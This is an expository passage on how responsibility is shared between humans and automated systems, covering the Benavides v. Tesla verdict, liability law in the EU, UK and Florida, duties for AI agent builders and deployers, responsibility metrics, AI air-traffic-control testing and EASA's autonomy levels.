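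Supporters of this view should openly accept that if responsibility must not exceed authority, a machine held responsible for an outcome must also have authority over it, including authority to refuse a human order. A designer therefore cannot keep the human in final command and also make the machine responsible for what the human commands. The view could also let manufacturers shift blame onto their products.

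A middle view is that people answer for what they do together with machines. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that an automated car does act, but as a subordinate that pursues human goals under human supervision, so its human partners answer for the result. To identify them, we ask who can start and stop the machine, who monitors and updates it, and whose goals it serves. The driver is mainly responsible for a car with driver assistance, while the company that runs and updates the fleet is responsible for a driverless taxi.

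The comparison with a subordinate is imperfect, because a human subordinate also answers for their own conduct, whereas here the supervisor answers for everything. The view could therefore recreate the moral crumple zone if we identify the supervisor by job title. It works only if we look for the people with real control, and if designers give whoever must answer for harm the information and means to correct the machine. It is still the most useful of the three views for someone dividing a task today, because it does not require us to settle what machines are.

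### Dividing the blame: Benavides v. Tesla

In 2025 an American jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between a driver and his car's manufacturer. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and travelling at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

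Much of the evidence counted against McGee. He accepted that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on, and that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been looking. The car had also displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

Other evidence counted against Tesla. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but did not brake or warn McGee about any of them. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brake. In three months of ownership, McGee had accumulated 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot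 on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

Tesla argued before the trial that the driver, McGee, was to blame, not Autopilot. The judge largely rejected this and held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defectively designed, according to Marquette University Law School. The jury found that both the defect and McGee's negligence had caused the harm, and assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, the law firm Hanson Bridgett reports. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company (Dockery, 2025, *Elon Musk's Tesla ordered to pay $243 million over crash*).

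In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported the appeal. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation. A case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

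The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business associations make the fullest case against the verdict in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that punishing a company for omitting further safety features will discourage it from offering any. The victims' lawyers had said Tesla should have included three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The associations object that such braking would respond to nonexistent threats and cause rear-end collisions.

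That is a serious objection to the braking feature, because needless interventions can easily outnumber useful ones. It does not apply to the road restriction or the camera, because neither makes a car brake in traffic. The associations say these two features were not customary in 2019, but Cadillac had been selling a system with both since 2017. Tesla also had its own record of this driver's behaviour.

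The victims' case was weaker on causation. Their experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from pressing the accelerator. A camera that responded to repeated inattention seems more likely to have made a difference, but only if it did more than sound another chime.

### How different laws assign answerability

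Legislators and courts have reached quite different solutions, some of which are not yet fully in force.

| Law | Who has to answer, or act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (1968) | Every moving vehicle must have a driver who can control it at all times | Since July 2022 an automated system that meets national rules can satisfy the requirement for a driver |
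| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | An authorised company answers for how the car drives itself; the user is immune from driving offences | Passed, but in 2025 the government expected the full scheme only in the second half of 2027 |
| Florida product liability law, as applied in Benavides | Driver and manufacturer each pay their own share | Under appeal |
| EU AI Act, human oversight of high-risk systems | Providers must make oversight possible; organisations using the system must appoint capable people to do it | Originally due from August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |
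| EU Product Liability Directive (2024) | The manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product, including software, even without negligence | Covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic originally required a human driver to be in control. An amendment in force since 2016 allows driver-assistance systems that meet United Nations technical rules or that the driver can override or switch off. Article 34 bis, added in 2022, allows an automated system to take the place of the driver. It applies only within countries that have suitable domestic laws, and those laws determine who pays for harm or faces prosecution. The United States is not a party to the convention.

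The British act is clearer about who answers for harm, because it names a company before any accident happens. An earlier act, from 2018, separates compensation from blame. The car's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured pedestrian does not have to prove what went wrong in the software. The weak point is the handover, because the user's immunity ends once the car has signalled them to take over and a transition period has passed. If that period is long enough for a typical driver but not for a slow one, the slow driver becomes answerable for a car they do not yet control.

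Htin is only partly right that laws such as the EU AI Act require a human to be present without ensuring that the human can oversee anything. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to give those people the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the act does not specify how much time overseers must have or how to test whether oversight works. It also leaves cars, aircraft and ships largely to other EU laws, so it is mainly a model for the machines most often discussed here. The Commission's proposal would postpone these oversight requirements to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

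The Product Liability Directive will probably matter more to victims. It helps them prove their claims, which is very hard when even a system's developers may be unable to explain what it did. A court must presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made negligence claims easier.

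The directive also treats shared fault differently from Florida's law. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same even if someone else contributed to the harm. If Benavides had arisen under the directive and the court had found the car defective, the victims could have claimed all of their compensation from Tesla, which could then have tried to recover the share owed by the driver, McGee. In Florida, Tesla owed the victims a third of their compensation, and they had to look to McGee, who had already settled, for the rest.

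### Duties for those who build and deploy AI agents

With AI agents, anyone who types a request may become a moral crumple zone, not just a trained and licensed driver or doctor as in the earlier examples. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report published in July 2026 by the American research institute Data & Society, argues that these users cannot be the safety mechanism. It quotes OpenAI's assurance to users of its ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control", and argues that control requires users to know what the system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, be able to direct it, and be able to intervene in time. A pause button alone meets none of these needs, because the user also has to know when to press it.

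Their main evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing how well AI agents did ordinary research tasks. The scientists could oversee an agent by auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it as it ran, or steering it with instructions and limits set beforehand. Steering caused an unexpected dilemma. An agent given brief instructions had to guess at the method, sometimes wrongly, but writing detailed instructions required the scientists to do much of the thinking themselves, which removed much of the reason for using an agent.

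Passi and Singh conclude that users should share the duty of oversight with builders, who make the agents, and deployers, the organisations that put them to work. In the form of the York sentences, their main recommendations become:

| Actor | Responsible for |
|---|---|
| Builder | Letting users trace each part of a result back to the steps that produced it |
| Builder | Providing controls that limit what the agent may do, with guidance on using them |
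| Builder | Showing each user the information that suits their task and expertise |
| Deployer | Securing access to the agent's logs and a right to independent review before adopting it |
| Deployer | Naming who may halt the agent, revoke its access or reject its results, and giving them time and training |
| Deployer | Setting up review by teams and by the organisation, so that oversight does not depend on one user |

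The argument is convincing about who can improve matters, since only a builder can make an agent's steps traceable and only an employer can give staff time to check them. Htin proposes a similar division of legal duties. Deployers would have a duty to design work that people can really oversee, developers would have a duty to demonstrate that their systems are robust, and both would have a duty to monitor and report failures. If nobody can explain a harm, Htin would have courts presume that the developer was negligent unless it can show that it followed a recognised standard.

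The laboratory example is less informative about safety-critical work. A scientist who finds a wrong method can rerun the analysis, but a patient or pedestrian may be hurt before anyone finds the mistake. Passi and Singh also say little about who should pay when the builder, deployer and user have each done part of their duty badly. Builders would probably reply that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose agent, which is a reason to limit their duty to what they control, such as logs and permissions, but not to remove it.

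### Whether shared answerability weakens everyone's care

Defenders of human command have a strong objection to all these ways of dividing responsibility. If several parties answer for safety, each may rely on the others, whereas a captain who knows that nobody else will take the blame has every reason to be careful.

In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard someone in another room apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the fit ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were listening too. But nobody had given these students a duty. In 1975 Thomas Moriarty staged thefts of a radio on a beach. Of the people nearby whom the owner had asked to watch it, 95 per cent tried to stop the thief, compared with 20 per cent of those asked only for the time. Together the experiments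 suggest that people neglect a responsibility that belongs vaguely to everyone, and are much more likely to act when someone asks them in particular to take on a specific duty. This is why the York method's search for duplicated duties is useful.

A company can also have financial reasons to take too little care, even when its duty is clear. Courts often judge negligence with the Learned Hand formula, under which a party should take a precaution if the burden of doing so is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. As an invented example, suppose that inattentive drivers will cause an average of $150 of harm over the life of each car, and that a camera costing $60 would reduce this to $50. The manufacturer ought to fit the camera, because it prevents $100 of harm for $60. But the manufacturer's financial incentive to fit it depends on how much of the harm the manufacturer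 has to pay for.

| The manufacturer pays for | Its cost without the camera | Its cost with the camera | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm | $150 | $60 + $50 = $110 | Fit it |
| A third of the harm in every case | $50 | $60 + $17 = $77 | Leave it out |
| A third of the harm, but only if it left the camera out | $50 | $60 | Leave it out |

The manufacturer saves money by fitting the camera only if its share of the blame exceeds 60 per cent under the arrangement in the middle row, or 40 per cent under the one in the last row. A jury that fairly assigns a company a third of the blame can therefore leave it with too little reason to improve its product.

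The punitive damages in Benavides more than reversed this effect, since Tesla owes nearly twice the victims' losses with them and would owe only a third otherwise. The dispute over punitive damages on appeal therefore matters as much for manufacturers' incentives as the dispute over who was at fault. The business associations are right that damages can also be too high, since a company that expects to pay far more than the harm it causes may withdraw a feature that saves lives overall. The EU directive partly avoids both problems, because the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victims their full losses but may recover part of the money from a driver who can pay. A regulator could also require the camera.

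The reply is weaker for the human operator. McGee, who bore two-thirds of the blame, reached for his phone even though a crash could have killed him. A larger share of liability would probably not have kept his eyes on the road. The threat of paying damages is likely to improve a company's decisions more than a driver's attention, because a company can calculate months in advance what a precaution is worth, and a bored driver makes no such calculation.

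Adding a second person to watch the same thing is the hardest case. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and the NTSB regarded both changes as improvements. Yet two people with the same duty to watch the road may each rely on the other, as the pilots in the takeoff accidents Billings described relied on an automatic warning. A company can reduce that risk by having one operator watch the road and the other watch the system's display, and by recording each operator's performance separately.

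## Measuring and approving the arrangement

Records of how each operator performs can also show whether operators influence the outcome as much as their job descriptions imply. If an operator must approve every decision but accepts nearly everything the machine recommends, the machine is in practice making the decisions. Whoever approves such an arrangement should therefore find out how much operators actually influence the outcome.

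### How much the human contributes

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate the human's share of responsibility. They measure only causal responsibility, meaning the human's actual influence on what happens. The human's share is zero if someone who knew everything the machine had done could predict every outcome, and rises to 100% if knowing the machine's behaviour would not help predict the outcomes at all.

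The model expresses this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For an outcome whose possible values have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p. It is zero when the outcome is certain. For a choice between two actions, it reaches its maximum of 1 when both are equally likely. Let Y be the machine's recommendation and Z the action that follows. When the human sees the recommendation and makes the final decision, the human's share is

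Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

where H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the recommendation.

Suppose a machine examines 1,000 used turbine blades from aircraft engines and recommends rejecting 200. An inspector makes the final decision. The table compares four inspectors, each of whom rejects 200 blades in total.

| The inspector | Rejects, of the 200 the machine would reject | Rejects, of the 800 the machine would pass | Human's share |
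|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Overrules it on 20 blades | 190 | 10 | 19% |
| Overrules it on 120 blades | 140 | 60 | 67% |
| Ignores it | 40 | 160 | 100% |

The inspector who overrules the machine on 20 blades passes 10 of the 200 it would reject, which gives an entropy of 0.286, and rejects 10 of the 800 it would pass, which gives 0.097. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.286 + 0.8 × 0.097 = 0.135. The entropy of rejecting 200 blades in 1,000 is 0.722, so the share is 0.135 ÷ 0.722, or 19 per cent. This differs from the percentage of decisions the inspector changed, which is only 2 per cent.

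Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that finds and classifies possible targets while an operator decides whether to fire. They described the machine and the operator by their sensitivity, or how well each can tell a real target from something that resembles one. They assumed the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is, and has independent evidence.

| Machine's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Operator's share |
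|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost 100% |
| Equal, and both poor | 60–80% |
| Equal, and both good | 40–60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0% |

The operator has the final word on every target in all five rows. A small share means that the operator can add little to the machine's judgment, not that the operator is careless, because a rational person who works with a much better machine usually follows it. Douer and Meyer warn that if the law still holds the operator fully responsible, it may expose them to unjustified liability, and they may also blame themselves for outcomes they hardly influenced.

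A large operator share can also be a bad sign. When the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator but its settings reflected a very different view of how serious each kind of error was, the operator's share rose from below 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. The operator relied less on an accurate machine because its designers had given it priorities the operator did not hold.

The model also gives the same result whether the machine waits for approval or goes ahead unless the operator objects, because it leaves out time. In practice, the two arrangements differ a lot when the operator is slow or distracted.

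The two researchers later compared the model with people's behaviour in laboratory experiments, where participants classified items with the help of systems of varying accuracy. The calculated shares correlated strongly with participants' measured influence and with how responsible they felt. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system, who relied on it too little and so took on more responsibility than was best for the result. Feeling responsible may therefore lead people to interfere when they have little to add. This would fit Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that adding a person to a more accurate AI made decisions worse.

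The score measures influence, whether or not it does any good. An inspector who decided every blade by tossing a coin would score 100 per cent. If the inspector and the machine were both always right, the inspector would score zero, despite being able to do the job alone. The score also does not reflect how much is at stake in each case. An inspector who overruled the machine once in 10,000 blades, and so kept a cracked blade out of an engine, would score about 0.2 per cent.

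A regulator should therefore not require a minimum share, because a company could meet it by encouraging pointless overrides. The score is more useful for identifying cases where the operator's share is close to zero but the contract or the law makes them answer for everything. In those cases, the design or the assignment of responsibility should change. The calculation also needs a long record made under stable conditions, so the company has to repeat it when the machine, the staff or the work changes.

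### How far one party limits the other's options

On a road, nobody can choose to do nothing, because a stationary car also affects the cars around it. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, therefore measure how far one party's action reduces the safe moves open to another. They compare what the party did with a default action that the rules of the situation prescribe:

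(safe moves the other would have had under the default − safe moves the other has now) ÷ safe moves the other would have had under the default

The score is positive if the party took options away and negative if it created some. A score of 1 means the party left the other no safe move, in which case George and colleagues hold it completely responsible for the other's situation.

Their simplest example has two vehicles in a single lane, on a grid where each can move up to four squares at a time. The default is to stay put. The left vehicle then has four safe moves, because there is little room behind it, and the right vehicle has six.

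| What the vehicles do | Left vehicle's effect on the right | Right vehicle's effect on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Move one square apart | (6 − 7) ÷ 6 = −0.17 | (4 − 5) ÷ 4 = −0.25 |
| Both move one square right | (6 − 5) ÷ 6 = 0.17 | (4 − 5) ÷ 4 = −0.25 |
| Move towards each other and collide | (6 − 5) ÷ 6 = 0.17 | (4 − 3) ÷ 4 = 0.25 |

Both vehicles did the same thing in the collision, but the right-hand vehicle has the higher score because the left-hand vehicle had fewer options to lose.

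The same idea could help to assess handovers, although George and colleagues consider only a single instant in which everyone acts at once. Suppose a driver has ten safe combinations of steering and braking if the car hands over control five seconds before an obstacle, but only two if it does so one second before. If the default is five seconds, the late handover scores (10 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.8. An investigator could then see that the car had removed most of the driver's safe options before the driver took over, which a record that the driver failed to brake would not show.

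This measure depends heavily on the default. When both vehicles move right, the left one scores 0.17 if the default is to stay put, but zero if the default is to keep moving at that speed. Choosing the default is partly a judgment about how people ought to behave. The measure also counts every safe move equally and assumes that everyone knows all the options, but a startled driver with two safe moves may see neither. George and colleagues tested the measure only in grid simulations.

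Douer and Meyer's score describes average influence over many future cases, so it suits someone deciding whether to approve a design, though that person still needs evidence that the machine can do the job. The action-space measure suits an investigator because it describes one event after it has happened.

### Examining a machine as a trainee controller

One way to get that evidence is to give the machine the exam a person would have to pass. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, using the basic course at NATS, which provides most of Britain's air traffic control. The course lasts five months and its content follows the UK aviation regulator's requirements. New trainees study theory and control traffic in about 30 simulated exercises, set in a fictional sector of airspace called Medway.

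The researchers rebuilt these exercises in a computer model of British airspace. They held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which of the curriculum's requirements a machine should have to meet.

| Competence | Treatment in the trial |
|---|---|
| Safety: keeping aircraft apart | In scope |
| Controlling: giving effective instructions | In scope |
| Planning: anticipating conflicts between aircraft | In scope |
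| Coordination: handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed | Partly in scope, with the agreements fixed in advance |
| Communication: speaking to pilots clearly and managing the radio | Out of scope; the agents sent instructions through software |
| Human factors: attitude to training, resilience after mistakes | Out of scope |

Developers could practise on the training exercises, but the researchers held back the examination exercises, as the college does with its students. In each round, an agent controlled three 30-minute simulations. An instructor watched, graded each competence on a four-point scale and wrote a report justifying the grades. A certified assessor then read the reports and judged each competence satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, a candidate must be judged satisfactory in every competence.

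Two prototypes, Hawk and Falcon, took the examination. Hawk follows rules its developers drew from training materials and interviews with controllers. Falcon searches for efficient flight paths that satisfy the safety requirements.

| Agent and date | Judged satisfactory in | Judged unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four competences |
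| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Neither agent passed. In explaining the safety grades, the assessors noted that both agents always kept aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, as the rules require, so a test that counted only breaches of these minimums would have given both a perfect score. But controllers are also taught to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no further ones. The assessors listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation for Hawk. If the radio had failed or a pilot had responded slowly, those aircraft might have come too close.

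Detailed reports also help developers. In Hawk's first assessment, the assessors criticised its short-term planning and noted that aircraft missed their agreed exit levels. Its developers changed how it identified conflicts and positioned aircraft, and in the second round every aircraft reached its agreed level. The improvement may be partly specific to the test, because the developers had read comments on the examination exercises. If the second round reused those exercises, they were no longer fully hidden from the developers.

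The researchers also checked whether instructors could judge machines consistently. At least seven instructors independently rated each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. This is far better than chance, and the instructors were about as consistent on machines as on people. But a borderline candidate's result could still depend on who was watching, so the separate assessor is a valuable part of the procedure.

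The trial has larger limits as evidence for approval. It covers only the first stage of training in a fictional sector, with two agents and three runs per round. Hawk's rules and Falcon's search also differ from the learning systems whose behaviour is hardest to predict. A human trainee who handles three exercises well can probably handle similar ones. But Kelly and colleagues found inconsistency in AI models, which suggests that examiners need to test machines on many more exercises, with small changes between them.

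The agents also worked alone. If NATS gave such an agent the competences covered in the trial, a human would presumably still handle the radio, and the two would have to work together. Nobody has examined that combination. The Überlingen collision, in which a controller's instructions contradicted a machine's, shows why it would need its own test.

### EASA's levels of authority

EASA, the European aviation regulator, classifies AI systems by how much they do without a human. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September describes Levels 0 to 3. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) explains the sublevels as they appear in the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft guidance. The table combines both sources.

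| Level | What the AI does | Who decides | Who oversees | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information in the background | The human | Nobody in real time, since it has no direct user | The human and the organisation, as before |
| 1: assistance | Sharpens what a person perceives (1A) or helps them choose (1B) | The human | The human who uses it | The human |
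| 2: cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) | Selects and carries out some actions, to help with the human's goal (2A) or as a partner in a shared one (2B) | The AI, but the human can override it at any time | The human | Predominantly the human |
| 3A: advanced automation with a remote human | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | The AI | A remote human, who steps in when alerted | Unsettled |
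| 3B: advanced automation without a human | The same | The AI | Possibly a separate automated system | Unsettled |

Levels 0 and 1 fit human-centred automation well. At Level 2 the machine gains authority while the human keeps most of the responsibility, so the arrangement is fair only if the override works in the time available. EASA recognised this difficulty in the 2024 edition of its guidance, which listed "managing shared operational authority" among its main challenges.

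At Level 3, the human no longer has the authority that would justify holding them responsible. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* keeps the human predominantly responsible up to Level 2B and puts the AI in charge at Level 3. This division establishes who makes the decisions, but not who would have to pay or face prosecution after an accident. EASA's September paper does not settle this and suggests that authorities ask applicants who "remains responsible for the decision or action". British law settles it for self-driving cars by naming a company in advance.

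The levels also describe only the share that the human has on paper. At a conference in Cologne in September 2026, Kairós Aeroespacial presented a cockpit system that helps crews compare options, as the journalist Matt Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The company stressed that the pilot "remains the decision-maker", which would put the system at Level 1. But if such a system became much better than pilots at comparing options, and pilots nearly always followed it, their share on Douer and Meyer's measure could fall below 20 per cent while the system stayed at Level 1.

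### The rule proposal and the draft guidance

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for showing that a system is reliable, for designing how people work with it, and for ethics. EASA wrote the rules in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that the rules prepare the industry for Levels 1 and 2 and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, but as of September EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal.

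Operations without a human present therefore fall outside the proposed rules. The draft guidance of 3 June 2026, Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper on AI, is the first to cover them. In announcing it, EASA (2026) wrote that Level 3 opens the way to operations in which the human is remote or "not present during the operation". The deadline for comments was 12 August, but EASA's consultation page still lists the draft as a proposed issue, so it is not final. Even a final version would not be legally binding.

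*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two kinds of oversight that the draft proposes for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. This works only if the system can detect its own errors, which the flight computers on Qantas Flight 72 could not. Under delegated oversight, an independent automated system replaces the human monitor.

Both kinds are meant to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system effectively. An automated overseer probably could not meet this requirement alone, although people could set its limits and review its records. An approver should also check that the overseer is independent of the system it monitors. If the two use the same sensors or similar training data, they may make the same mistake.

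The draft would also change how EASA weighs benefits against risks. Certifiers have traditionally assessed what happens when a system fails, without giving credit for accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, EASA could lower the assurance it requires by one level if a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, except where failure would be catastrophic. This supports the argument for shared responsibility, because a machine's safety benefits would count in its favour. However, the assessment should also include any skill that people lose by relying on the machine.

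### What an approver should ask

EASA's September paper suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. In a 2026 opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority*, Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong adds that investigators should be able to reconstruct a decision or handover, and that permission may need to lapse when conditions change. The table combines questions from both sources with others raised by the evidence on human supervision.

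| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What may the machine decide, where, and what must nobody use it for? | Written limits, and tests showing what it does when conditions move outside them |
| Can it do the job safely, and not only avoid accidents? | Hidden tests with many small variations, graded by experts on method as well as outcome; a trial in which it runs alongside the existing system without controlling anything |
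| Do the human and the machine have the information they need? | A comparison of what each knows, with measured error rates and a list of shared sensors |
| Can the human do what the design expects? | Billings's checks, applied to slow operators during unexpected failures, with results for the whole range of people |
| How much does the human really influence decisions? | Overrides and their outcomes from a trial with ordinary staff, and the human's calculated share |
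| Do the two work better together than either alone? | Results for the human alone, the machine alone and both together |
| Can investigators reconstruct what happened? | A complete record of a sample decision and a sample handover, read by someone outside the company |
| Who answers for each duty, and can they carry it out? | A list of duties made by the York method, with a named holder, time and resources for each |
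| What would end the approval? | Limits on errors and changes, with a named person who must act when the system exceeds them |

An applicant may answer several of these questions by promising that a human will check everything. EASA would accept a version of this answer for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may not need formal qualification. If they rely on the output without verifying it, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

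Accepting human review in place of evidence that an AI tool works is sensible as long as people really check the output, but it also gives a company a financial reason to claim that they do. An approver could test the claim by planting errors in the output. If reviewers find 12 of 20, their review is a useful extra check but a poor substitute for showing that the tool works.

The more harm a failure could cause, the more evidence should be required. A tool that sorts maintenance records for later review doesn't need the same tests as a system with authority over an aircraft. But the claim that a human can always intervene should not by itself qualify a system for less demanding tests.

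### Signs that a division is failing

A good division of work between people and a machine can deteriorate after approval because people adapt to the machine, developers update it, or the work changes. The most obvious measure to monitor is how often people overrule the machine, but that number is ambiguous on its own. In an invented example, an organisation checks afterwards whether each override was right.

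| | Overrides per 1,000 decisions | Of which right | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 20 | 15 | Normal operation |
| Later, pattern A | 40 | 35 | The machine makes more errors, or conditions have changed |
| Later, pattern B | 40 | 15 | People trust the machine too little, or weigh the risks differently from its designers |
| Later, pattern C | 2 | 2 | The machine has improved, or people have stopped checking |

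Pattern C is the most dangerous because it looks like success. To find out whether the machine has improved or people are letting its errors through, somebody has to re-examine a random sample of the decisions that people accepted. If the machine's error rate has not fallen, people are missing its errors. Where the outcome takes years to appear, as in cancer screening, an independent expert may have to judge the sampled decisions before the outcome is known.

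Approval times are easier to interpret. Most people need more than a minute to read a 300-word plan, so someone who approves it in four seconds has not read it. A few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide such fast approvals, so the organisation should count how many approvals took less time than reading requires. A slow approval doesn't prove that the person read the plan, since they may have been doing something else.

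Another sign is that people leave alerts unread or acknowledge them at once without acting. The usual cause is too many false alarms, and telling staff to pay attention will not fix that. The organisation should compare the number of alerts with the number that needed a response, then raise the threshold or improve the detection. Other signs include handovers that take longer than the design allows, falling scores when people practise without the machine, and use in conditions that the approval excluded.

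These figures are useful only if someone has to respond to them. Uber and Tesla both had records of driver inattention before their fatal crashes but made little use of them. Approval of the arrangement should therefore specify what the company must do when each warning sign appears. If, say, reviewers grant more than one request in twenty too quickly to have checked it, the company might have to send them fewer requests, slow the machine down, or switch off the function until a named manager has found the cause.
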